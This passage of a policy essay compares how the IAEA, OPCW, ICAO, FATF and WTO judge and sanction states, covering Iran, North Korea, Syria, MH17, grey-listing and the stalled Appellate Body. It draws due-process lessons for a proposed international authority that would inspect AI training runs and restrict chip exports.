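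In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four sponsors replied that the statute obliges the Board to report a finding and that the Board had repeatedly delayed doing so to give Iran time. In November they added that, according to Director General Rafael Grossi, no technical obstacle currently prevented inspectors from reaching the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

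Iran's argument that compliance was impossible does not apply to the June 2025 finding, which concerned conduct before the attacks. The argument is stronger against the later complaints, since the war resumed in February 2026 and inspectors could have been killed. But Iran has also not sent the agency updated written reports on its nuclear material, which would not require anyone to enter a damaged building. Before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify where that uranium is now.

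Iran has a reason to withhold even a letter about its uranium, because disclosing the location could help somebody bomb it. A state under an AI agreement would have the same fear about disclosing a data centre if other members could attack it, as in the MIRI drafts. The authority would therefore need to keep locations secret from member governments, at least until it found a serious violation.

A tribunal could have ruled on each issue separately, for example by upholding the original finding, excusing Iran from admitting inspectors during active fighting, and still ordering it to file written reports. The Board could have done the same, but in its September resolution it only reaffirmed the two earlier resolutions and demanded compliance.

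The referral has changed little in practice. At a Security Council meeting on 27 October, Grossi asked for immediate access, but China and Russia can veto any new sanctions, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In November, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). As of 19 November, the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

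### North Korea in 1993

The Board acted much faster against North Korea. Inspectors' samples in 1992 suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection of two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste, and the agency showed the Board American satellite images of them. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme. It also objected to inspections based on another country's intelligence.

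In March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, less than two months after Blix's demand, the Board found North Korea noncompliant and reported it to the Security Council. The Council urged North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions.

North Korea's objection to the satellite images was weaker than it sounds, because the IAEA also had its own samples and was asking only to inspect the sites. An inspection would have been North Korea's best way to prove the Americans wrong, but a government that suspects inspectors of working for its enemies will not be reassured by a request to let them in.

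The Board gave Iran years to answer and North Korea only weeks, yet neither government provided the answers the agency wanted. Two cases are too few to settle whether allowing more time works, but they suggest that a determined government cares less about how long it has to answer than about what it expects to happen afterwards, particularly if powerful allies can protect it in the Security Council.

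### How members check one another on chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) polices the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its written rules give an accused state a clearer procedure than the IAEA's do, though practice may differ.

An OPCW member that suspects another of a violation can ask it for clarification, and the other member has 10 days to respond. The accuser can instead send the request through the 41-member Executive Council, which forwards it within 24 hours. If the answer is inadequate, the accuser can ask for further clarification and have the organisation's experts examine the matter. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the accuser can request a special session of all the members.

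A member can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The inspected state cannot refuse, though it can negotiate "managed access", such as covering secret equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. The Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accuser and the accused are excluded from that vote but can take part when the Council later reviews the inspectors' report. In that review, the Council can consider billing the accuser for an abusive request.

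The Chemical Weapons Convention's safeguards are fairer than those in the MIRI drafts, which borrow challenge inspections but do not require the accuser to recuse itself. Nobody knows how well the convention's safeguards would work in a real dispute, because no member requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years. Governments may fear retaliation, or embarrassment if the inspection finds nothing.

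A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW named those responsible for several chemical attacks in Syria, but it ended in 2017 after Russia vetoed its renewal. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted to have the organisation identify attackers itself. The Investigation and Identification Team, which does this work, is not a court and cannot punish anyone. It examines samples, munitions, flight records and witness statements, and decides whether there are reasonable grounds to believe that a particular party carried out an attack.

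### The suspension of Syria

In April 2020 the team concluded that Syria's air force had used sarin, a nerve agent, and chlorine in three attacks in 2017. That July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the gaps in its earlier declarations. Syria did not do so. On 12 April 2021 the team published another report, which attributed a chlorine attack on the town of Saraqib to the air force.

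Nine days later, the Conference of all the member states suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office in the organisation. This was the first such suspension since the OPCW began work in 1997 (Quinn and Masterson, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, 2021). The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, and Syria voted against (JURIST, *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog*, 2021). The convention required two thirds of those voting, so Syria's vote did not affect the outcome.

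Syria called the decision illegitimate and accused its supporters of encouraging foreign-backed terrorists, according to Al Bawaba's *Why is Syria Condemning The OPCW?* (2021). The Russian Federation (2021) called it "truly a black day" for the organisation. They also made a more serious procedural case, arguing that only the Security Council could assign blame for an attack, so the 2018 vote had in effect amended the convention without the required consent. They also complained that the team had not visited the attack sites and had relied on witnesses and samples from the government's opponents.

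The states that supported the team replied that the convention lets the Conference act on any question within its scope, including compliance. That reading is plausible, but the text does not explicitly mention identifying attackers, and a large minority of members had opposed the idea in 2018. An independent legal opinion would have been valuable. The OPCW could have asked the International Court of Justice for one, with the UN General Assembly's permission, but did not. Syria could not take the dispute to the court alone because the convention requires the other side's consent.

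Syria's complaint about the evidence was weaker because its government had refused to cooperate with the team. A state should not be able to keep investigators out and then criticize them for not visiting. The team still had to allow for the risk that opposition witnesses were lying, so it compared their accounts with laboratory results and other records. But only the team's colleagues and the governments about to vote checked its reasoning before the vote.

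Under the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), Syria would regain its suspended rights once the Director-General reported that it had completed all the measures demanded in July 2020. These terms were better than many sanctioned parties get, because they specified what Syria had to do and left the first assessment to an official rather than to its accusers.

The members later changed the condition for restoring Syria's rights. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government opened sites to inspectors. In November 2025 the Conference let the Executive Council restore those rights "taking into account any progress made", and added that this set no precedent, according to the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025).

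On 9 July 2026 the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, more than five years after the suspension. Sixty-seven states sponsored the decision, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. The OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances", DW reports. Two months earlier, according to Newsday, the OPCW had announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets that Assad's government had never declared. The discovery confirmed that Syria's declarations had been false, but it did not prove who had attacked Saraqib.

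It was sensible to reward a new government before it had destroyed every shell. However, because the decision was not allowed to set a precedent, the next suspended state cannot rely on the same treatment, even if it makes the same progress. An AI agreement could instead provide for partial restoration of rights from the start. For instance, a state could regain its vote when inspectors enter its data centres and its access to imported chips when they finish.

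### Civil aviation and the MH17 appeal

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, also lets governments judge other governments, but its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, allows appeals. Under Article 84, the ICAO Council decides disputes about the treaty that the parties cannot settle by negotiation. Council members that are parties to the dispute cannot vote. Either side can then appeal to the International Court of Justice, or to an arbitral tribunal if the parties agree on one. On most matters, an appeal suspends the Council's decision until the court or tribunal rules.

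Australia and the Netherlands used this procedure against Russia in March 2022, over the missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 above eastern Ukraine in 2014 and killed 298 people. On 12 May 2025 the Council found Russia responsible, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025). The UK government said a clear majority of Council states had decided that Russia broke the treaty's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The American Society of International Law dates the formal decision to 30 June.

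Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice on 18 September 2025. It challenged the Council's jurisdiction, choice of law and factual findings, and alleged "fatal procedural violations" (Associated Press, *Russia appeals global aviation agency's decision blaming it for downing MH17*, 2025). It also claimed that the investigation was conducted under an "interested party", the Netherlands, and used evidence that Ukraine had fabricated (Meduza, *Russia appeals U.N. aviation authority ruling holding it responsible for 2014 downing*, 2025).

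The Netherlands has an interest, since 196 of the dead were Dutch. That is a reason to examine its evidence carefully, but it does not make the evidence false. Russia also weakened its complaint about procedure by withdrawing from the Council's proceedings in 2024. In July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights independently found Russia responsible, in a case the Netherlands had also helped to bring.

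In 2020, the International Court of Justice ruled on appeals by four Arab states that had closed their airspace to Qatar. The states complained that the ICAO Council had voted by secret ballot, without deliberating or giving reasons. The Court rejected the complaint because the appeals raised a legal question about jurisdiction, which it could decide for itself, but said it would be better placed to hear future appeals if the Council explained its decisions. The Court has more need of such an explanation in Russia's case, which concerns the facts as well as the meaning of the treaty.

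The three organisations differ most in who may vote and what the loser can do next.

| | IAEA | OPCW | ICAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided in the main case | Board of 35 states | Conference of all members | Council of 36 states |
| Majority needed | More than half of those voting | Two thirds of those voting | More than half of all Council members |
| Can the accuser vote? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the accused vote? | Yes, if it has a seat | Yes | No |
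| Can the accused appeal alone? | No, if the finding is that the agency cannot verify | No | Yes |
| Effect of an appeal | None available | None available | Usually suspends the decision |

The aviation rules are fairer to the accused, but suspending every decision during an appeal would be dangerous in arms control. The appeals over Qatar took two years. A state that had hidden a weapons programme could continue it for that long, and an AI developer could train several generations of models. An AI authority could allow the same appeal but keep urgent restrictions in force, if the tribunal could lift them early.

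### What voting by states does to impartiality

The strongest argument for letting governments vote on findings is that a finding can lead to economic sanctions or even war, and politically accountable officials should consider these consequences. The IAEA Board's discretion also helped Iran, which gained a 15-month delay that a court applying the statute strictly might not have allowed. Inspectors need governments to support their conclusions anyway, because they cannot force a state to let them in.

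A government weighing the consequences of a finding may vote for one it thinks is poorly supported, or against one it believes. China and Russia voted against both the June 2025 finding against Iran and the September 2026 referral. The United States voted for the referral while it was at war with Iran. Its vote may have reflected the evidence, but Iran had an obvious reason to doubt this, as would any government in its place.

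Voting also makes it hard to treat similar cases alike. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. The IAEA Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in noncompliance or report it to the Security Council. There were good reasons for leniency, since South Korea had cooperated and the quantities were tiny, but it was also an American ally. Without a written explanation comparing the case with others, outsiders cannot tell how much each of these facts affected the decision.

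Barring interested states from voting would be an easy improvement. If the four sponsors had not voted on Iran's referral, it would still have passed by 19 votes to 3, and Iran would have lost one of its better arguments. The rule would have to cover more than formal complainants, since the IAEA's procedure does not require a complainant. It could exclude any state that drafted the accusation, supplied decisive evidence or was fighting the accused state. It should not exclude every ally or rival, because too few states would be left to vote.

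In AI, every country with a competing company can gain from a finding against State A, even if it did not propose the finding, so it would not be enough for only the proposing country to stand aside. But excluding all these countries from the whole process would exclude most of the engineers who can interpret computer logs.

It would be better for an independent panel to establish the facts and for the governments on the council to decide the response. The panel could employ engineers from these countries but bar them from cases involving their former employers' competitors. It would decide whether the firm in State A had carried out one large training run or two permitted ones, and publish its reasons. The council could then warn State A, restrict its chip imports or do nothing, but it could not overturn the panel's finding.

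## How the Financial Action Task Force lists states

If the council only warned State A, it would take nothing from the country directly. But chip suppliers, banks and insurers might respond by no longer dealing with State A's firms, including those that had never broken a rule. This would be a sanction by publication, a public statement that carries no legal penalty but leads others to act in ways that harm the target.

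The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the best-known body that works this way. The G7 countries created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and its mandate later grew to include the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. FATF writes standards, checks whether countries meet them and publishes the names of those with the most serious gaps. It has about 40 members, but regional partner bodies extend its network to more than 200 countries and territories, according to FATF (2026).

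FATF publishes two lists of countries, described in its *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*. The "grey list" names countries under increased monitoring, which have promised to fix their faults by agreed deadlines. The "black list" names high-risk countries. FATF calls on governments to make their banks run extra checks on business with black-listed countries and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures such as closing branches of those countries' banks.

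At its October 2026 meeting, FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list. It left North Korea, Iran and Myanmar on the black list, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA. The June grey list in FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) had 22 names, so 18 remain: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen.

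### From evaluation to listing

The process usually starts with a mutual evaluation, in which experts from other countries examine a country's laws and how well they work. Under FATF's October 2024 procedures (FATF, 2024), the country must show that it complies. As with the IAEA, a compliant country may be unable to prove it, especially if it has few statisticians to document what its police and banks do.

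The experts grade the country on 40 recommendations, which mostly concern its laws, and on 11 outcomes, which concern results. FATF refers the country to its review group if any of the following is true:

- The country gets one of the two lowest grades on at least 15 recommendations. The threshold in the previous round of evaluations was 20.
- It gets one of those grades on at least three of six key recommendations, which cover matters such as making terrorist financing a crime and checking the identity of bank customers.
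- Its results are low or moderate on at least nine outcomes, with at least two of them low.
- Its results are low on at least six outcomes.

A government with "direct and specific knowledge" of a serious problem can also nominate another country for review. FATF also reviews countries that stay outside the system or do not let it publish their evaluations on time.

In October 2024 FATF changed which of the referred countries it reviews first. It now prioritizes its own members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries with more than $10 billion in broad money, which is roughly cash plus bank deposits. The previous size threshold was $5 billion in financial assets. Other countries normally go into a pool that FATF watches less closely. FATF amended the procedures again in June 2026, according to its page on the 2022 procedures.

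A country under active review usually has 12 months to correct its faults before FATF names it. A regional panel of experts then assesses its progress. If the panel is satisfied, the country can leave the process without appearing on a list. Otherwise the panel draws up an action plan, and FATF asks a senior politician to commit to it. FATF puts the country on the grey list once its plenary, the meeting of all members, adopts the plan.

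| Stage | What FATF does | What the country can do |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Sends experts from other countries | Supply evidence, comment on drafts and put its views to the plenary |
| Nomination by another government | Decides whether to open a review | Explain itself, if it has a representative in the review group |
| Observation | Waits, usually for 12 months | Fix the main faults and avoid publication |
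| Panel assessment | Grades the progress on each task | Meet the panel in person |
| Action plan | Sets tasks and deadlines, then publishes the name | Discuss the plan, or refuse it and risk the black list |
| Monitoring | Reviews progress reports | Ask to report more often after substantial progress |
| Removal | Sends a team, normally for two days, and then decides | Show the team that the reforms work |

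The last steps in leaving the grey list can take months. The FATF added Monaco to the list in June 2024 (NEWS.MC, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*, 2026). Monaco got a preliminary pass in June 2026 but still had to satisfy the visiting team (Tanti, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*, 2026). It came off the list in October, four months after the pass and 28 months after the listing.

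A country gets good notice compared with those on the UN terrorism lists. It knows its grades, tasks and deadlines, and much of the evidence is its own laws and statistics. Even countries on the black list get specific reasons. FATF told Iran in October that its law did not adequately criminalise terrorist financing and that its reservations to two UN conventions were too broad. FATF also warned Vietnam that it would consider further steps unless the country made tangible progress by the next meeting.

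The decision rules are less favourable to the country. If the regional panel agrees on a proposal, FATF's members need a consensus to change it. If the panel, the review group and the plenary all fail to agree, the country's existing status continues. A country trying to leave the list therefore stays on it when governments disagree, whereas the UN Ombudsperson's reverse-consensus rule takes a person off in that case. Disagreement in the panel also hurts a country at the end of its observation year, when FATF draws up an action plan unless the panel agrees that the country has done enough. The country's allies have one more chance to resist in the plenary, which must agree to every public statement by consensus.

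A country cannot appeal its listing to an outside body. FATF has an internal quality review for evaluation reports, but the evaluated country cannot start one alone. Two other participants must raise the same serious concern within two weeks, and FATF officials and members decide whether it has merit. One stated purpose of the review is to prevent poor assessments from damaging "the FATF brand". The review could catch a misreading of a law, but it does not cover the later decision to put the country on a list. A country that disputes its listing has to persuade the governments that listed it, or complete the plan anyway.

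### How a list reaches banks

FATF openly intends its lists to have economic consequences. It says in its description of the process that public warnings put pressure on countries to fix their faults "in order to maintain their position in the global economy". The pressure works mostly through banks, which have to estimate how likely each customer is to be laundering money.

National regulators relay FATF's listings to the firms they supervise. On 30 October 2026 the US Treasury's financial crimes office told American institutions to consider FATF's position when reviewing their obligations and policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The Securities Commission of The Bahamas (2026), in *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions*, encouraged the firms it licenses to include the grey list in their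 risk assessments, even though FATF does not ask for extra checks on those countries. A bank that ignores such a notice may have to explain itself to its regulator if something goes wrong, so it is somewhat misleading to describe banks' response to a listing as the free choice of the market.

The political scientist Julia Morse studied this mechanism in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) and found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing to FATF's standard faster than unlisted ones. Banks used the lists to judge risk, which raised the cost of business for listed countries and gave their own banks a reason to lobby for reform. This pressure is weaker on a country that does little business with foreign banks, which may help explain why FATF has had little success with North Korea.

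### How much a listing costs

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, gives the most cited estimate of how grey-listing affects capital inflows. It found that inflows fell by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP when a country joined the grey list. Kida and Paetzold used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, and a machine-learning method to select which of many economic and political factors to control for.

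In an economy of $350 billion, about the size of Pakistan's when FATF listed it in 2018, an effect of that size would come to almost $27 billion a year. That is more than ten times the foreign direct investment Pakistan was receiving, so the average is a poor guide to what any one country will lose. The method also cannot control for factors the data do not measure. FATF often lists countries during a war, a debt crisis or a change of government, and investors might have left anyway.

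Other researchers have found smaller effects or none. In *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki used records from SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. They found that the number of payments grey-listed countries received fell by up to 10 percent, while the number they sent did not change. In *Bank Secrecy in Offshore Centres and Capital Flows* (2017), Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro found no general effect of FATF blacklisting on capital flows. One possible reason is that customers who want weak controls can use the list to find countries that have them.

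These results may be consistent, because the number of payments can fall slightly while a few large investors leave. Together they make it likely that a listing does some economic harm to many countries, but they do not show how much any particular country lost.

### Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates

FATF put Pakistan on the grey list in June 2018, after the United States and Britain led the push to nominate it. The action plan had 27 tasks. By June 2021 Pakistan had completed all but one, which was to show that it investigated and prosecuted the leaders of terrorist groups under UN sanctions. FATF kept it on the list and added seven tasks on money laundering, which came from a separate regional evaluation. It removed Pakistan on 21 October 2022, after an on-site visit.

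In July 2021 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, reportedly told members of his party that India's efforts had kept Pakistan on the list. Pakistan said this proved the process was political. His remark is good evidence that India lobbied, but it does not show that the listing was wrong, because the unfinished task concerned a serious failure. Pakistan had a better complaint about the seven extra tasks. A country that has nearly finished its plan should be able to leave the list by completing it, and any new faults should go through a separate procedure with its own notice and observation period.

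The United Arab Emirates joined the grey list in March 2022 and left in February 2024. KnowYourCountry's *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 23 February 2024* (2024) omits it from the list. The Emirates left in less than half the time Pakistan needed, although critics regarded Dubai as a major centre for dirty money. FATF answered that the Emirates had completed its plan. A rich government can hire investigators and pass laws quickly, so identical rules may produce very different results even without favouritism.

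Foreign direct investment in the Emirates rose in both 2022 and 2023, which is hard to reconcile with an average loss of 7.6 percent of GDP. It might have risen more without the listing, but an oil exporter with plenty of capital is less vulnerable when banks are cautious.

A country that FATF has removed from its list can still be publicly listed as high-risk by another body. The European Commission's *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level* explains that the Commission has its own mandate to identify high-risk countries. After FATF delisted the United Arab Emirates, the European Parliament objected in April 2024 to taking the country off the EU list, and it stayed there until 2025.

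### Criticisms and FATF's replies

The oldest objection is that a small group writes rules for everyone else. None of the 18 countries and territories on the grey list is a member of FATF. FATF does list members, and South Africa and Turkey were both on the list in February 2024, but they had seats at the meetings that decided their cases. FATF replies that experts from each region carry out the reviews and that every country can meet its panel, but non-members still have no vote in the plenary.

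A related complaint is that FATF is hard on poor countries and easy on rich ones. FATF (2024) predicted that its new criteria could halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the current round. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, welcomed the attention to differing risks but wanted higher standards for the financial centres that handle illicit money, according to RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024). Keatinge is right that a few weak checks in a large financial centre can do more harm than many in a small economy. The rule that gives priority to members and high-income countries partly addresses this, but FATF still refers them only if they fail the same tests as other countries.

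The concession to the least developed countries is also smaller in the procedures than in the announcement. FATF announced that these countries would not get priority for review unless it agreed that they posed a significant risk. Under the procedures, however, those above the $10 billion threshold go into the pool unless the review group agrees that they do not pose a significant risk. If the group cannot agree, a country would be spared under the announcement but not under the procedures. The least developed countries that do enter a review normally get two years of observation instead of one.

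Political bargaining is harder to measure because FATF keeps its discussions confidential. The main safeguard against it is that rating thresholds trigger most reviews automatically, which gives governments less opportunity to single out their enemies. Panel members must also act as independent experts and disclose conflicts of interest. But governments make the final decisions, and they can nominate another country for review even if it has not met the thresholds.

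Listing may do the most harm to people who have no part in the process. A bank that earns a few thousand dollars a year from a charity working in Yemen may close the account rather than pay for extra checks and risk a fine. Families who depend on money from relatives abroad can lose their cheapest way of receiving it. According to FIN-FSA's summary, FATF's position is that banks should not cut off whole classes of customers and that legitimate charity work, humanitarian aid and remittances should continue. That is the right policy, but FATF cannot make a bank keep an unprofitable customer, and neither FATF nor the bank gives the charity a hearing.

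### A warning from an AI authority

An AI authority could list states with weak oversight of AI, much as Trager and colleagues propose certifying states. Suppose State A had too few inspectors and accepted developers' reports without checking them. The authority could publish these findings and leave chip suppliers, investors and cloud companies to decide how to respond.

The authority has taken nothing from State A itself, but the purpose of its list is to make other people withdraw their business. The authority therefore intends State A's loss and ought to answer for it. The argument that public bodies should be free to publish what they know is much weaker here than for urgent product warnings, such as when a food agency warns people about contaminated milk without first holding a hearing.

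Treating a listing as mere information would also let the authority easily avoid any hearing the agreement required. If it lacked the evidence to restrict State A's chip imports, it could list the country and wait for suppliers to stop shipping. Courts might then refuse to hear State A's challenge because the listing would not be a formal order. In the Hesai case, for instance, American judges did not accept that reputational damage alone required due process. The founding agreement should therefore make the listing itself open to review.

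The procedure for naming a state can differ from the one for an order, and it should be stricter about timing. The authority can lift a pause within an hour, but suppliers and investors may remember an accusation even after it is withdrawn. The authority also has little reason to hurry, because a shortage of inspectors is a lasting problem and a few weeks spent hearing State A would add little danger. If a particular training run needs urgent action, the authority should pause it. It should publish the country's name without a prior hearing only if people need the warning to protect themselves, for example because a model on sale there is helping criminals break into hospitals' computers.

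FATF's private observation period is worth copying because it lets a country fix the problem without losing anything. A year would be too long for AI, because developers might release several new models in that time, but three months might be enough to hire outside inspectors and start checking reports. Numerical thresholds would also help, provided that the authority graded against tested standards. Without those standards, the scores would be political judgments that only looked precise.

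The authority should list findings about State A's system of oversight and leave disputes about a single firm's training run to the independent fact-finding panel. It could also certify individual firms in a listed country if independent inspectors had checked their logs. Chip suppliers would then have a reason to keep serving compliant firms, and those firms would not have to wait for their government to reform. Any certification scheme carries the risk of judging firms only by their country, as the *Shrimp/Turtle* dispute showed.

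A listing also needs an expiry date. By June 2026 FATF had deferred its reviews of Haiti and Syria, so its earlier statements about them stayed in force. The notice from the Securities Commission of The Bahamas acknowledged that those statements might no longer be accurate. An AI listing could lapse after a year unless the authority renewed it on current evidence. If a war or disaster kept inspectors away, the authority could extend the listing for a shorter period.

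If a tribunal found that State A had been listed by mistake, the authority should publish the correction as prominently as the original listing and send it to every regulator it had notified. Compensation would be harder to work out than for a pause, where the firm can count the idle days. A supplier that had cancelled a contract might blame the listing, the price or regional politics, and State A could rarely prove which was the real reason. A fixed payment for each month of wrongful listing would be crude, but State A would not have to prove why each supplier cancelled.

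## Appeals and remedies in trade and investment disputes

State A's difficulty in proving its losses from a mistaken listing concerns the remedy, which is what a tribunal does for a party that has won. A tribunal can annul a measure, removing its legal force, as the EU's courts did for Kadi. It can also order the losing side to follow the rules from now on, or order compensation for harm already done. How much each remedy helps the firm in State A depends on whether the mistaken pause is still running.

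| Remedy | If the firm wins during the pause | If it wins after the 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Annulment | It can resume training at once | It clears its name but gets no money |
| Order to comply in future | It can resume once the losing side obeys | It has some protection against the same mistake |
| Compensation | It is paid for lost days, but the pause may continue | It can recover up to $60 million |

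Trade tribunals mostly order future compliance, and investment tribunals mostly award money. Neither would normally hear a claim against an AI authority, which would probably also be immune in national courts. But a state that carried out the authority's order could face claims in both kinds of tribunal.

### The stages of a trade dispute

At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a government that thinks another has broken the trade rules must first ask it for consultations. If the consultations fail, usually after 60 days, the complaining government can ask the Dispute Settlement Body, a meeting of all the members, to set up a panel, normally of three experts. The accused state can block the first request for a panel but not the second, because the members then set up the panel unless they all agree not to.

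Brazil has reached this stage in a dispute over US duties of 25 and 12.5 percent on its goods. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the two governments held consultations on 25 September and the United States objected to Brazil's first request on 24 November.

The panel hears both governments and shows them a draft of its report so that they can point out errors before the report is final. An AI tribunal should do the same. If its draft described the firm's two training runs as one, the firm's engineers could identify the sentence that was wrong and correct it.

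The WTO was designed to let either side appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing group of seven members, three of whom hear each case. A state that loses gets a reasonable period, usually no more than 15 months, to change its measure. If it does not, the winner can ask permission to retaliate, typically by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. The retaliation may not exceed the continuing damage to trade, and the loser does not normally pay for harm it caused earlier.

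The European Union began a World Trade Organization (WTO) case in January 2019 over American duties on Spanish olives, and won. The United States did not comply, so in October 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the EU could retaliate by up to $13.64 million a year, according to *EU gains right to retaliate to tune of $13.64 million annually* (Kanth, 2025). WTO members authorised the retaliation that December, nearly seven years after the case began. The EU can now make some American goods more expensive, but this does not compensate the Spanish growers who lost sales.

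Retaliation is even less useful to a small country. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against the United States over online gambling, but higher tariffs on American goods would mainly have raised prices for its own residents. State A would face the same problem if its only remedy against a much larger country were permission to restrict trade with it.

### Appeals into the void

WTO members appoint the Appellate Body by consensus, so a single government can prevent an appointment. The United States began blocking all appointments in 2017, and by 11 December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a new appeal. The United States argues that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never accepted, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. In November 2026, Colombia introduced, for the 102nd time, a proposal from 132 members to begin filling the vacancies,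 and the United States rejected it.

WTO members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal against it is pending. A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges, and the report never becomes binding. The winner then cannot use it to obtain permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. According to Wikipedia's *Appellate Body*, 32 panel rulings had been appealed this way by April 2025.

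The United States has appealed to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body while keeping it from functioning. On 24 February 2026 it blocked appointments to the body for the 95th time and also appealed against a panel ruling on its Inflation Reduction Act, according to Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. The panel had found that some of the act's tax credits broke trade rules, according to the South Centre (2026), a research organisation of developing countries.

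Under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), created in April 2020, some WTO members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead of to the non-functioning Appellate Body. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists 34 participants, including China, Japan, the United Kingdom and the EU. The EU's 27 countries are also WTO members individually, so the arrangement covers 61 of the WTO's 166 members, but not the United States or India.

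By spring 2026 the arbitrators had decided two appeals, and a third was under way, according to The IPKat's *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*. The first concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries. In the second, decided in July 2025, they reversed a panel that had sided with China over court orders preventing patent holders from suing abroad. The arrangement therefore offers a real appeal and has produced a ruling against a major power, but two decisions in six years are a small sample. It also cannot help Brazil if the United States loses their dispute and appeals to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body.

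An AI agreement could fail in the same way if each member had a veto over the judges. In trade disputes, a vacant tribunal benefits the government that broke the rules, because its measure stays in place while the appeal is pending. If an AI authority's orders stayed in force during appeals, a vacancy would instead harm the sanctioned firm, which could not get a pause order overturned. But if every order lapsed whenever the tribunal could not sit, a powerful state could free its own company by blocking a judge's appointment.

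It would be safer to let judges serve until their successors arrive and to have an outside body fill long vacancies, as with the independent reviewer. The first ruling should become final if nobody is available to hear the appeal. In October 2026, WTO members discussed making panel reports final.

### The shrimp case

Before it lost its judges, the WTO's Appellate Body issued one of the clearest rulings on the procedure a state owes other states. The United States required its shrimp boats to fit their nets with turtle excluder devices, trapdoors that let sea turtles escape before they drown. With some exceptions, a 1989 law let a country sell wild-caught shrimp to the United States only if the State Department certified that the country protected turtles about as well as the Americans did. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

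In October 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the United States could restrict shrimp imports to protect sea turtles, under an exception in the trade rules for conserving natural resources. But a state may not use that exception to discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably, and the Appellate Body found that the United States had done so. The United States had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had not tried seriously to reach one with the four complainants. It had given exporters around the Caribbean three years to adapt and the complainants about four months. It also refused shrimp from boats that used turtle excluder devices if their country had no US certificate.

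The certification procedure was also faulty. An applicant country had no formal chance to be heard, or to answer arguments against it, before the State Department decided. The department gave no written reasons. It published a list of the countries it had certified, and a rejected country found out when its name was not on it. There was no appeal or other review.

The Appellate Body called this arbitrary. It relied partly on a rule that governments must administer their trade laws impartially and reasonably, and it derived minimum standards of transparency and fairness from that rule. It reasoned that a state invoking an exception to its obligations should take particular care to observe due process.

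The United States kept the import ban but changed the procedure for certifying countries. Under new guidelines in 1999, the State Department would tell a country why it was likely to refuse certification, listen to its answer and reconsider a refusal on request. It would also accept protection programmes different from the American one if they worked as well. The hearings made the ban much easier to defend, and Malaysia's challenge to the revised system failed in 2001.

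An AI authority that certified states would have little excuse for offering less due process. The United States acted alone and had never promised the exporters a hearing, while State A would have joined the agreement on the understanding that the authority would treat it fairly.

### Security exceptions

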